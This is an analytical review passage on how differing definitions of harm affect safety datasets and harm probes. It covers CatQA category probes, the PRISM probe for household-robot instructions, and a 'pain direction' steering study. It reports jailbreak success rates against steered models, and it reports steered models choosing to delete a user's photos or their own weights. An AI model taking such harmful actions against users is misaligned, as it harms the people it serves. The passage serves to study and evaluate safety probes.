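A harm probe that passes every test for wording and refusal can still do badly on a new dataset if the people who labelled that dataset defined "harmful" differently. They may have judged whether the wording is offensive, whether the topic is prohibited, what the user intends, whether an answer would help someone cause injury, what happened afterwards, or whether the exchange breaks a company's rules.

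Consider the request "My ex blocked me and moved away. Could you please help me find her new address?"

| What the annotator judges | Is the request harmful? |
|---|---|
| Offensive wording | No, it is polite |
| Prohibited topic | No, unless all questions about addresses count |
| Malicious intent | Perhaps, but the user might only want to return her belongings |
| Assistance that enables injury | Yes, because a correct answer could lead a stalker to her door |
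| Bad outcome | Unknown until the model has answered and the user has acted |
| Breach of policy | Yes, if the policy protects private addresses |

Two probes could give opposite answers about this request, and each could be right by its own training labels.

Many datasets mix these senses. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) tests safety with HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories. These include malware and physical harm, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice, which are easier to see as breaches of policy than as injuries. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that deletes emails without permission, which breaks safety rules for agents but may not fit any conventional category of harmful content. The taxonomy in *Opir* (2026) also has labels for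 safe texts on sensitive topics, such as advice on preventing harm.

### Two lists of harms

BeaverTails, which supplied the harmful prompts for Maruyama and Pace's probes, has 14 categories of harm. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has 12. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes the MLCommons list as a reference point for several leading laboratories, although many groups still use their own definitions.

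| | BeaverTails | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators or evaluators judge | A question together with its answer | A model's answer to a prompt |
| Condition for a harmful label | Risk in at least one category | Violation of the assessment standard |
| Categories with no clear namesake in the other list | Animal abuse, controversial topics and politics, misinformation, non-violent unethical behaviour | Defamation, intellectual property, specialised advice |

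Neither dataset's labels describe a prompt alone. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 99,734 question-and-answer pairs from 16,851 prompts, about six answers per prompt. Each label applies to a pair, so a dangerous question can appear in a safe pair if the answer removes the risk. If an experimenter gives each pair's label to its question, a probe that reads only the question can match at most four of six labels when four of the six answers are unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives this mismatch as one reason BeaverTails labels change when researchers check them against another policy. Another is that BeaverTails's categories are broader and more subjective than those on lists like MLCommons's.

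The BeaverTails categories also overlap. Ji and colleagues state that they "are not exclusive", and annotators could assign several to one pair. The labels for hate speech and discrimination have a correlation of 0.408. If each category covered 10% of the pairs, about 47% of the hate speech would also be labelled discrimination, compared with 10% if the labels were independent. The categories for violence and non-violent unethical behaviour are also correlated, which is plausible because the violence category includes incitement and help with crimes that need no physical force.

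OpenAI's moderation rules resolve some overlaps between categories by excluding content from one of them. Hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, counts as harassment instead of hate. AILuminate's hate category permits answers that demean people for their profession or politics. Neither list counts such content as hate, but only OpenAI's explicitly moves it to another harmful category.

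Mo and colleagues tried to merge nine safety datasets, including BeaverTails, into one list of harm categories. They combined hate speech with discrimination because the two often occurred together, leaving 15 categories, but 35% of the unsafe items still belonged to more than one. Three language models labelled all 32,460 items and disagreed on 12,327 of them, or 38%. That figure overstates the disagreement about harm itself, because a model that chose one extra category for an item also counted as disagreeing.

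### Six definitions on the same conversations

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) measures how much labels change when only the definition changes. It compares six definitions each of hate speech, harassment and non-violent crime. Four are based on published lists: OpenAI's moderation rules, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate and Nvidia's AEGIS. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, wrote the other two. One is a single paragraph, and the other is a "constitution", a long document with required elements, exclusions and worked examples.

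GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, applied each definition to 392 conversations from HarmBench. Four people also labelled the conversations, using the constitutions. The second column of the table gives the range of disagreement between pairs of these seven sources. The last two columns show how often three people, or three models from different companies, did not all agree about the user's intent when they used the same constitution. All figures are per 1,000 conversations.

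| Category | Disagreement between sources | Three people not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 to 20 | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Harassment | Between the other two | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 209 to 587 | 301.0 | 84.2 |

For non-violent crime, the two sources that agreed most differed on about 82 of the 392 conversations, and the two that agreed least differed on about 230. Berlin and Swanda attribute this to the breadth of the category, which includes crimes as different as piracy and drug manufacture, so a paragraph can't settle what belongs in it. Definitions of hate speech, by contrast, all depend on protected characteristics, which they say a sentence can convey.

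AILuminate has a separate category for intellectual property, while Berlin and Swanda's constitution counts piracy as non-violent crime. The AEGIS text they used covers chemical weapons, which their constitution excludes, and even kidnapping. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about which category a harm belongs in. Two sources can both regard piracy as harmful and still disagree about whether it is a non-violent crime, so these figures matter more for a probe of one category than for a probe of harm in general.

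The low figures for hate speech are weak evidence that the definitions agree on it. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so probably few of the conversations contain any. A disagreement rate of 20 per 1,000 is about eight conversations. Two definitions could produce that rate if each flagged four conversations and they had none in common. They would then agree on 98% of the conversations, but only because neither definition flagged them.

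Harassment is an example of this problem. Berlin and Swanda's error rates imply that people labelled about 40 of the 392 conversations as harassment. Version 1.5 of the constitution missed 48% of these and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the rest. It therefore agreed with the human labels on about 94% of all conversations, but found only about 21 of the 40 harassment cases.

The human labels were closest to the constitution's for non-violent crime, but this isn't independent support for it, since the annotators worked from it. They also departed from it in places. Three of the four did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, although the constitution covers piracy. An appendix mentions 100 similar cases, which would be 255 per 1,000. But the human and model majorities differed on intent in only 91 cases across all three categories, so either the votes varied among those 100 or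 the models also did not flag some of the piracy.

### What a single judge can hide

GPT-5.4 applied all six definitions, so the comparison shows how they differ as one model interprets them. Where a short definition leaves out a detail, GPT-5.4 has to rely on its training. If two definitions leave out the same detail and GPT-5.4 fills it in the same way for both, they look more alike than they would if two moderation teams with different habits applied them. GPT-5.4 might also consistently misapply one definition, which would look like a difference between definitions.

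Berlin and Swanda's second experiment suggests that a different judge could have changed the HarmBench results substantially for the paragraph definitions. Six models labelled real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection, first with the paragraph definitions and then with the constitutions. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a conversation contained harassing content in 47.2 of every 1,000 conversations when they used the paragraph, compared with 1.5 when they used the constitution.

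Each model also labelled each conversation only once for each definition. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that a model can give different labels on different runs. This variation hardly matters when sources differ on 82 conversations, but the lowest figure for hate speech, 3 per 1,000, comes from a single conversation.

Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate have no separate category for harassment, so Berlin and Swanda assembled a definition of harassment for each from passages about threats, sexual harassment or hate. Part of the measured disagreement about harassment may come from how they did this.

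### Disagreement among people

A detailed definition can't remove disagreement about how much harm is too much. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). A language model had written versions of each request at 11 intended levels of harm, from 0.0 to 1.0. The researchers mostly chose prompts from the middle of this range.

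People disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. Ratings differed widely, for example, on a question about the academic literature on self-harm. Some policies prohibit the topic, but the question has an obvious scholarly use.

The evidence that people disagree little about prompts at the extremes is weak, because only about nine of the 150 prompts were meant to be at levels 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1.0. Ratings near the end of a scale also have less room to vary. But the finding that people disagree about borderline prompts doesn't depend on the extremes, and a probe's threshold matters most for borderline prompts.

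Crowdworkers who labelled BeaverTails agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a question-answer pair was safe. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 51% of the time. If every pair had one correct label and each annotator independently got it wrong 10% of the time, two annotators would agree 82% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 97% of the time. Voting can't help in the same way if annotators disagree because they apply different standards.

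People can also confuse one category of harm with another. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) gave 251 students short scenarios about biased AI systems in hiring and medical diagnosis. The students and ChatGPT-4 chose up to two harms that might affect a patient, job applicant or other party. The paper reports 40 scenarios in the study design but 15 in a later passage. Some respondents chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence, which Tantalaki and colleagues call "interpretive spillover across harm categories".

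They don't count these errors, but their results suggest that a few can matter. When the scenario concerned a hiring system trained on unrepresentative data, 12% of respondents chose this kind of violence as a harm to the system's developer. The published percentages are consistent with two people out of 17. The association still had a p-value of 0.004 in the study's exploratory test and was included in its final table of harms. The study is about the consequences of biased systems, so it doesn't measure how often annotators make such errors with prompts.

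### What disagreement does to a probe's score

Suppose a probe reproduces definition A perfectly and an experimenter scores it against definition B. The probe is wrong on exactly the items where the definitions differ, so its accuracy equals their agreement rate. With Berlin and Swanda's lowest disagreement for non-violent crime, 209 per 1,000, a perfect probe would score 79.1%. With the highest, 587 per 1,000, it would score 41.3%. An experimenter who saw only the 41.3% might conclude that the probe had learned nothing.

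For a probe that makes errors, let d be the share of items on which the definitions differ and e the share on which the probe differs from A. If d and e add up to no more than 1, then

1 − d − e ≤ accuracy against B ≤ 1 − |d − e|

When the two definitions disagree on 20.9% of items (d = 0.209) and a probe trained on definition A has a 5% error rate on A (e = 0.05), its accuracy on the other definition is between 74.1% and 84.1%. It exceeds 79.1% only if more than half of its errors on A fall on items where the definitions differ. Better training on A doesn't raise the upper limit, because a probe that matches A perfectly scores exactly 79.1%.

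Some classifiers may therefore fail on new data because its labels follow a different definition of harm. For instance, Zhao and colleagues added examples to adapt their classifier to an OpenAI moderation dataset, and those examples may have taught it what OpenAI meant by "unsafe". In Wang and colleagues' experiment, one probe detected none of the HarmBench prompts. A difference in definition is unlikely to explain that whole failure, since most of those prompts would count as harmful under nearly any definition.

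Two labels that coincide too often also can't be independent controls for each other, as in the invented example of harm and rudeness. The correlation between hate speech and discrimination, for instance, is 0.408. If both were equally common, a probe that detects hate speech perfectly, and nothing else, would have an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.408/2, or about 0.70, when scored against the discrimination labels. This would look like evidence that the probe detects discrimination too.

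### Better labels

The most useful remedy is multi-label annotation, in which annotators answer a separate yes/no question about each category. An experimenter can then count how many items have both labels, one or neither, and choose a balanced set. But annotators may not follow the instructions. Berlin and Swanda found that people often filed a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, without also marking non-violent crime. A limit on the number of categories annotators can choose, such as the two allowed in Tantalaki and colleagues' study, forces some of these omissions.

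Excluding the shared items is simpler but doesn't make the labels independent. If a dataset contains only hate speech and discrimination, removing the items with both labels makes each label the opposite of the other. Independence requires some items with both labels and some with neither.

Items on which two definitions of the same harm disagree are worth keeping, because they can show which definition a probe follows. Removing them would raise the score of a probe trained on one definition and tested on the other, and would hide the difference between the definitions.

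Explicit boundary rules make labels more consistent. In the WildChat experiment, the constitution reduced disagreements between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 about harassing intent from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. But consistent labels can still be wrong. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures and missed 26 HarmBench conversations that people considered harassment, 17 of them requests for defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators marked 23 of the 26 as harassment. Berlin and Swanda don't publish their constitutions because they consider them open to misuse, so other researchers can't apply the same rules to new prompts.

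Putting a definition into the prompt creates a further risk for probing. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), which trains models to detect harmful content, warns that if each dataset always comes with the same definition, the definition identifies that dataset. A probe could then detect which dataset an example came from by using the added text.

Graded labels preserve differences that yes/no labels lose. Li and colleagues compared a safety classifier's outputs with people's ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.403 for the classifier's yes/no labels, 0.364 for its probabilities, and 0.386 for random guesses. Most of the test's prompts are borderline, which favours graded outputs, but harm probes will also be used on borderline prompts.

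An experimenter could train a probe to predict the average rating, but would also need to report the spread. An average of 50 could mean that everyone chose 50, or that half chose 0 and half chose 100. A single graded label still leaves out systematic differences between people. GPT-5 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of 0.195 when Li and colleagues gave it examples of that person's ratings, and 0.256 when they gave it average ratings instead.

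## Probing one kind of harm against another

Questions about weapons and questions about fraud can come from the same dataset, take the same form and be refused equally often. When they do, a probe that tells them apart must be using something else, such as the topic or the kind of harm, so one category of harm can serve as an attribute control for another. Three studies divide harm into kinds, and the strength of their evidence depends largely on the negative examples each one used.

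### Fifty-five categories and ten harmless prompts

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of the 55 categories in CatQA, such as weapons, employment scams and racial hate. For each probe, they used ten CatQA questions as the harmful class and ten Alpaca instructions as the harmless class, apparently the same ten instructions for every probe. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the main experiments on Qwen2 7B. They took activations from the output of each layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and used every token of a prompt instead of only the last.

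Shah and colleagues held out a tenth of the data for testing. A tenth of 20 prompts is two, on which a probe could only score 0%, 50% or 100%. The accuracies averaged about 90% and none was below 84%, so the team almost certainly scored individual tokens. If they also split the data by token, the test tokens came from the same prompts as the training tokens, and a probe could do well by memorising prompts.

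To test whether each category depends on a single direction, they deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the result, as Jiang did. On Llama, the new probes did nearly as well as the originals. On Qwen, the average accuracy didn't change, but the AUROC fell.

| Model | Accuracy, first probes | Accuracy, retrained probes | AUROC, first probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
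|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The new probes are also linear, so these scores show that more than one linear direction separates the classes, as Jiang found for parity and bracket counting. Shah and colleagues take the scores as a sign that each category may have a nonlinear representation, but that doesn't follow from the success of linear probes. The scores also don't show that the remaining directions concern harm, because the difference between a CatQA question and an Alpaca instruction would survive the deletion of one direction just as easily.

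### Whether the 55 directions are really one

Shah and colleagues then asked how many dimensions the 55 probe directions span. They put the weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much of the vectors' combined length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions, K, that accounts for a chosen share, τ, of the total:

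(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) ÷ (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

With τ at 0.95, K was 1 in every layer of Llama except the second-to-last. Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a low-rank space with one dominant direction.

If all 55 vectors have the same length and the same cosine, c, with one another, the first direction's share is (1 + 54c) ÷ 55. A share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95, or an angle of about 18 degrees, so the probes for racial hate and employment scams are nearly the same.

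The shared harmless prompts could explain this. Suppose the average activations of the 55 harmful categories and of the harmless prompts are all equally far from some central point, in mutually perpendicular directions. Nothing in this arrangement unites the harmful categories. But if we subtract the harmless average from each category's average, any two of the resulting directions have a cosine of 0.5, and a single direction accounts for 51% of the total. If the harmless average is 4.3 times as far from the centre as the category averages, the share rises to 95%. Alpaca's instructions might well be that far from CatQA's questions because of their form alone. Shah and colleagues fitted their probes by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages, but the fitted probes would also rely on anything that distinguishes the ten Alpaca prompts from the harmful questions.

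Several of their results suggest that the probes share a boundary of this kind. They ran the probes over ordinary web text and listed the ten words each probe scored highest. The lists for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, have nine words in common, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". They also sorted the 55 weight vectors into clusters and compared the clusters with CatQA's broader groups of categories, using an index that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The index averaged 0.0003, and its highest value in any layer was 0.072.

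The retrained probes also count against the claim that harmfulness is one-dimensional. Like the first set, their directions were nearly parallel to one another, with one direction accounting for at least 84% of the total in every layer. Shah and colleagues had deleted the first set of directions before retraining, so this is a second shared direction that separates the same prompts. The rank measures how much the 55 probes differ from each other, not how many directions can separate the prompts.

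To test the 55 probes on new sources, Shah and colleagues combined them, flagging a prompt if any of the probes did. They used 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Mean accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. In Llama, the combined probe recognised HarmBench prompts best in the middle layers and tended to classify them as safe in the first and last ones. In Qwen, it missed far more of them. It flagged few mathematics problems. If the 55 probes were independent and each had a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined probe would flag 94% of harmless prompts, so the low rate is further evidence that the probes mostly agree. It is only weak evidence that they can recognise harmless requests, because mathematics problems are very easy to distinguish from harmful prompts. When Shah and colleagues tried harmless sentences with alarming words, a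 probe gave the word "weapons" a score of 0.92 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives.

Steering Llama's activations along the dominant direction, away from the harmful side, raised the share of safe replies to JailbreakBench from 89% to as much as 100% and cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak method from 94% to 50%. On Qwen, the jailbreak method succeeded every time with or without steering. Steering along this direction therefore affects Llama's behaviour, but Shah and colleagues compared it only with no steering, and a random direction of the same length might also have disrupted harmful replies.

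A comparison of one harm with another would avoid the shared negatives. If W, D and H are the average activations for weapons, data theft and harmless prompts, then

(W − H) − (D − H) = W − D

and the harmless average drops out. The experimenter would first remove any question that belongs to both categories, such as one about stealing weapon designs from a company's computers, then train a probe on the rest and test it on whole held-out prompts. If the probe did no better than chance, the 55 labels would add nothing that a linear probe could find. If it succeeded, a text classifier would have to do clearly worse on the same questions before the result counted as more than vocabulary.

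Even then, this probe could be detecting weapons or the absence of data theft. Scoring it on a third category, such as tax fraud, would help to distinguish the two. Ten questions per category are too few for these tests. Shah and colleagues did not probe one kind of harm against another, so their results can't distinguish a common representation of harm from a boundary between CatQA and Alpaca.

An easier check would keep the Alpaca prompts and shuffle the 550 harmful questions into 55 arbitrary groups of ten. If probes for these groups had the same effective rank as probes for the real categories, the low rank would not depend on the categories.

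### Dangerous words and dangerous actions

In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a check of that sort on two kinds of harm. (They are a different team from the one that tested probes on cleaned prompts.) They study language models that plan household tasks for robots. An instruction has content danger if its wording expresses the harm, as in "ignite the curtain". It has physical danger if the wording is harmless but the action is harmful, as in "microwave an egg". A later version of the paper renames the two kinds textual and physical jailbreaks.

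Wang and colleagues' probe, PRISM, is a logistic regression on the last token's activations in one layer. The main test uses 300 safe and 300 unsafe instructions from SafeAgentBench. They divided the unsafe ones with a list of 25 keywords, such as "drop" and "break". They labeled the 113 that contained a keyword as content danger and the other 187 as physical danger.

Across four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, PRISM was 86.2% to 87.7% accurate and wrongly flagged 11.7% to 13.7% of the safe instructions. The researchers also trained probes on one kind of danger alone and tested them on both kinds.

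| Unsafe instructions used in training | Content danger detected | Physical danger detected |
|---|---|---|
| Content danger only | 87–91% | 20–33% |
| Physical danger only | 68–85% | 77–81% |
| Both (PRISM) | 94–97% | 79–82% |

A probe trained on physical danger detects most content danger, but a probe trained on content danger fails to detect physical danger. If the model represented the two dangers separately, we might expect poor transfer in both directions. The keyword rule could explain the difference. A probe trained on content danger can rely on words like "break", which the physical danger class lacks by definition. A probe trained on physical danger has to use other features, some of which also apply to content dangers such as igniting a curtain. Because these are detection rates at a fixed threshold, a shift in scores could also account for part of the failure.

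Wang and colleagues also measured an angle of 72 to 76 degrees between the two probes' weight vectors. Both probes used the same safe instructions as negatives, which would tend to make their directions more similar. For a baseline, they randomly split the 300 unsafe instructions in the 3B model's data into groups of 113 and 187, trained two probes in the same way, and repeated this 200 times. The random groups gave an average angle of 60 degrees (standard deviation 1.6), and no split reached the 76 degrees of the real groups.

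This control is worth copying because, without it, a reader might take an angle of 60 degrees as evidence of two separate concepts, when two samples of the same mixture produce the same angle. The real groups are 16 degrees further apart, which chance can't explain. But the keyword rule guarantees that the groups differ in vocabulary, so the extra angle doesn't show that the model distinguishes physical danger from harmful content. No random split could preserve the keyword difference, because every content danger instruction has a keyword and no physical danger instruction does. Wang and colleagues also ran the random splits only on the smallest of the four models.

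### A near-perfect score and its replacement

Wang and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of instructions to test PRISM without the help of harmful wording. Each pair contains a safe instruction and a slightly changed version that creates a physical risk, such as metal in a microwave or liquid near a powered device. None of the risky versions uses direct harm words like "burn", "shock" or "poison". On the 3B model, PRISM was 99.6% accurate and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the safe instructions. When prompted to judge each instruction, the same model rejected 67.8% of the safe ones.

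Even when words like "burn" are banned, other words can reveal which version in a pair is risky. The pairs cover only ten types of risk, with about 100 pairs for each. Both members of a pair are on the same side of the split, but a test pair about metal in a microwave could still have dozens of similar pairs in the training data. If "metal" mostly appears in the risky versions, a probe needs to learn only that word to identify them.

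The revised paper replaces this set and no longer relies on its near-perfect scores. The new set has 650 combinations of a household object and a place to put it, each phrased in several ways. The danger depends on the combination. To take an invented example, a fork is dangerous in a microwave and safe in a drawer, while a china bowl is safe in both. A word-count classifier scored at chance on the new set, whereas a similar one had detected 70% of the physical danger on SafeAgentBench, not far below PRISM's 79% to 82%.

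PRISM's AUROC on the new set was 0.905 when Wang and colleagues split the instructions at random. A control with labels unrelated to physics also scored above chance, so the probe could memorise combinations that appeared in both the training and test sets. The control applies Hewitt and Liang's method to whole prompts, with one arbitrary label for each combination instead of each word. When they held out whole combinations, PRISM's AUROC fell to 0.718 and the control's to 0.398.

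A balanced design can produce a control score below 0.5. If a fork is dangerous in half of the places it appears and the experimenter holds out one of the dangerous ones, the fork is mostly safe in the training data, and a probe that relies on the object alone will tend to get the held-out case wrong. The same effect may have lowered PRISM's score. Counting the full gap of 0.32 as knowledge of physics would still be misleading, because a probe that ranked instructions at random would beat this control by about 0.10. The researchers also chose the layer using random splits, which let the held-out combinations influence the choice.

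An AUROC of 0.718 is much less impressive than 99.6% accuracy, but it is better evidence. It suggests that the activations carry some information about which combinations are dangerous, beyond what the individual words reveal. It doesn't show that this information differs from the model's representation of other harms, because physical danger is the only harm in the new set.

### Pain, fear and sadness

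Both of these studies used safe prompts as negatives. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) instead used neighbouring states in *The Pain Axis*. They looked for a direction that represents pain, including humiliation and repeated failure, and asked whether it responds to harm directed at the model itself. They don't claim that models feel pain.

Their main dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe kinds of pain, and the other five are controls that each share one property with pain: fear, negative emotion, bad events in the world, painless bodily sensations and neutral statements. In 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activation for the control categories from the average for the pain categories, then removed the directions along which the control sentences varied most. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on held-out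 natural sentences.

They also measured how much the choice of negatives changes the similarity between directions. The pain direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion. When they rebuilt all the directions with neutral sentences as the only negatives, these cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Shared harmless prompts could have raised the cosines among the 55 categories in the same way. The lower figures aren't the true values either, because subtracting an average that includes fear automatically pushes the pain direction away from fear.

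The researchers then scored 420 short conversations, standardising the scores so that the average was zero. Conversations in which the user insults, threatens or manipulates the model averaged +0.43 on the pain direction. Those in which the user describes their own suffering averaged −0.60, and neutral conversations averaged −0.35. The order was reversed on the fear direction, where conversations about the user's suffering scored higher than those with harm directed at the model.

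But the two groups differ in content as well as in who is harmed, since one contains hostility and the other grief and illness. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that users aimed the same words at themselves, as in "I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot". This reduced the pain score's rise above neutral conversations by about half. They also wrote 60 kind messages addressed to the model, which averaged −0.03, about 40% of the way from the neutral score to the hostile one. Being addressed directly therefore seems to account for part of the effect, and harm for another part.

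### Separating harm from relief

For a behavioural test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to engage with questions about their own states, then added the pain direction to the activations and asked the models to choose between two buttons. In the original design, one button "relieves your pain" but deletes the user's poems and family photos, while the other does nothing. Adding the pain direction raised the rate at which the 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful button from 0% to 55%.

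That button combines the promise of relief with the harm. When its description included only the deletion, the steered model chose it 75% of the time. The rate was 73% with "resets your internal state but" added in front, and 62% with "relieves the user's pain but". The promise of relief therefore didn't attract the model to the button. When relief came without the harm and the alternative did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model.

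The next table gives the share of first choices that went to the harmful option when no relief was promised. The fear, sadness and random directions had the same length as the pain direction.

| Harmful option and alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
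| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

Sadness produces much of the same effect as pain in three of the five rows, and on the 72-billion-parameter model it led to the first choice slightly more often than pain did (54% and 51%). Pain and sadness differ clearly only in the comparisons with a lamp. With fear as the only neighbouring control, the effect would have looked specific to pain, so a control direction has to be a close neighbour to be informative. The alternative offered mattered as much here as the direction.

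A small set of random directions can also be a misleading control. The original experiment used ten. Across the two larger models, pain produced more harmful choices than these did on all five harmful buttons that promised relief, with p-values from 0.019 down to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Those tests treat each scenario as a separate observation, so they don't account for how much random directions differ from one another. When the researchers tried 100 random directions on the 32-billion-parameter model, 22 matched or exceeded pain on these buttons overall. The formula for shuffled probes gives a p-value of 0.23 for this result. On each of four comparisons without a promise of relief, at most five of the 100 matched pain, giving a p-value of at most 0.06.

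In one check, the researchers asked which button would be "better" to press and which would be "worse". The unsteered model always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. The steered model never gave the opposite answers, which a model that preferred harm should have given. On 52% of prompts, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions, so steering seems to make the model name that button whatever the question is. General confusion is an unlikely cause, because the steered model still answered 99.6% of simple two-option questions correctly.

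Tagliabue and colleagues therefore don't interpret the choices as a preference for harm. They also drop relief-seeking as an explanation. Steered models pressed the relief button again more often when it failed to switch off the steering than when it worked, but the gap was nearly as large with a random direction (52 points) as with the pain direction (58 points), so it mostly reflects whether any steering was still active. They still claim that the pain direction disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm, but only in fine-tuned models from one family and within a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength most choices barely changed, and at one and a half times the strength they depended on which button came first.
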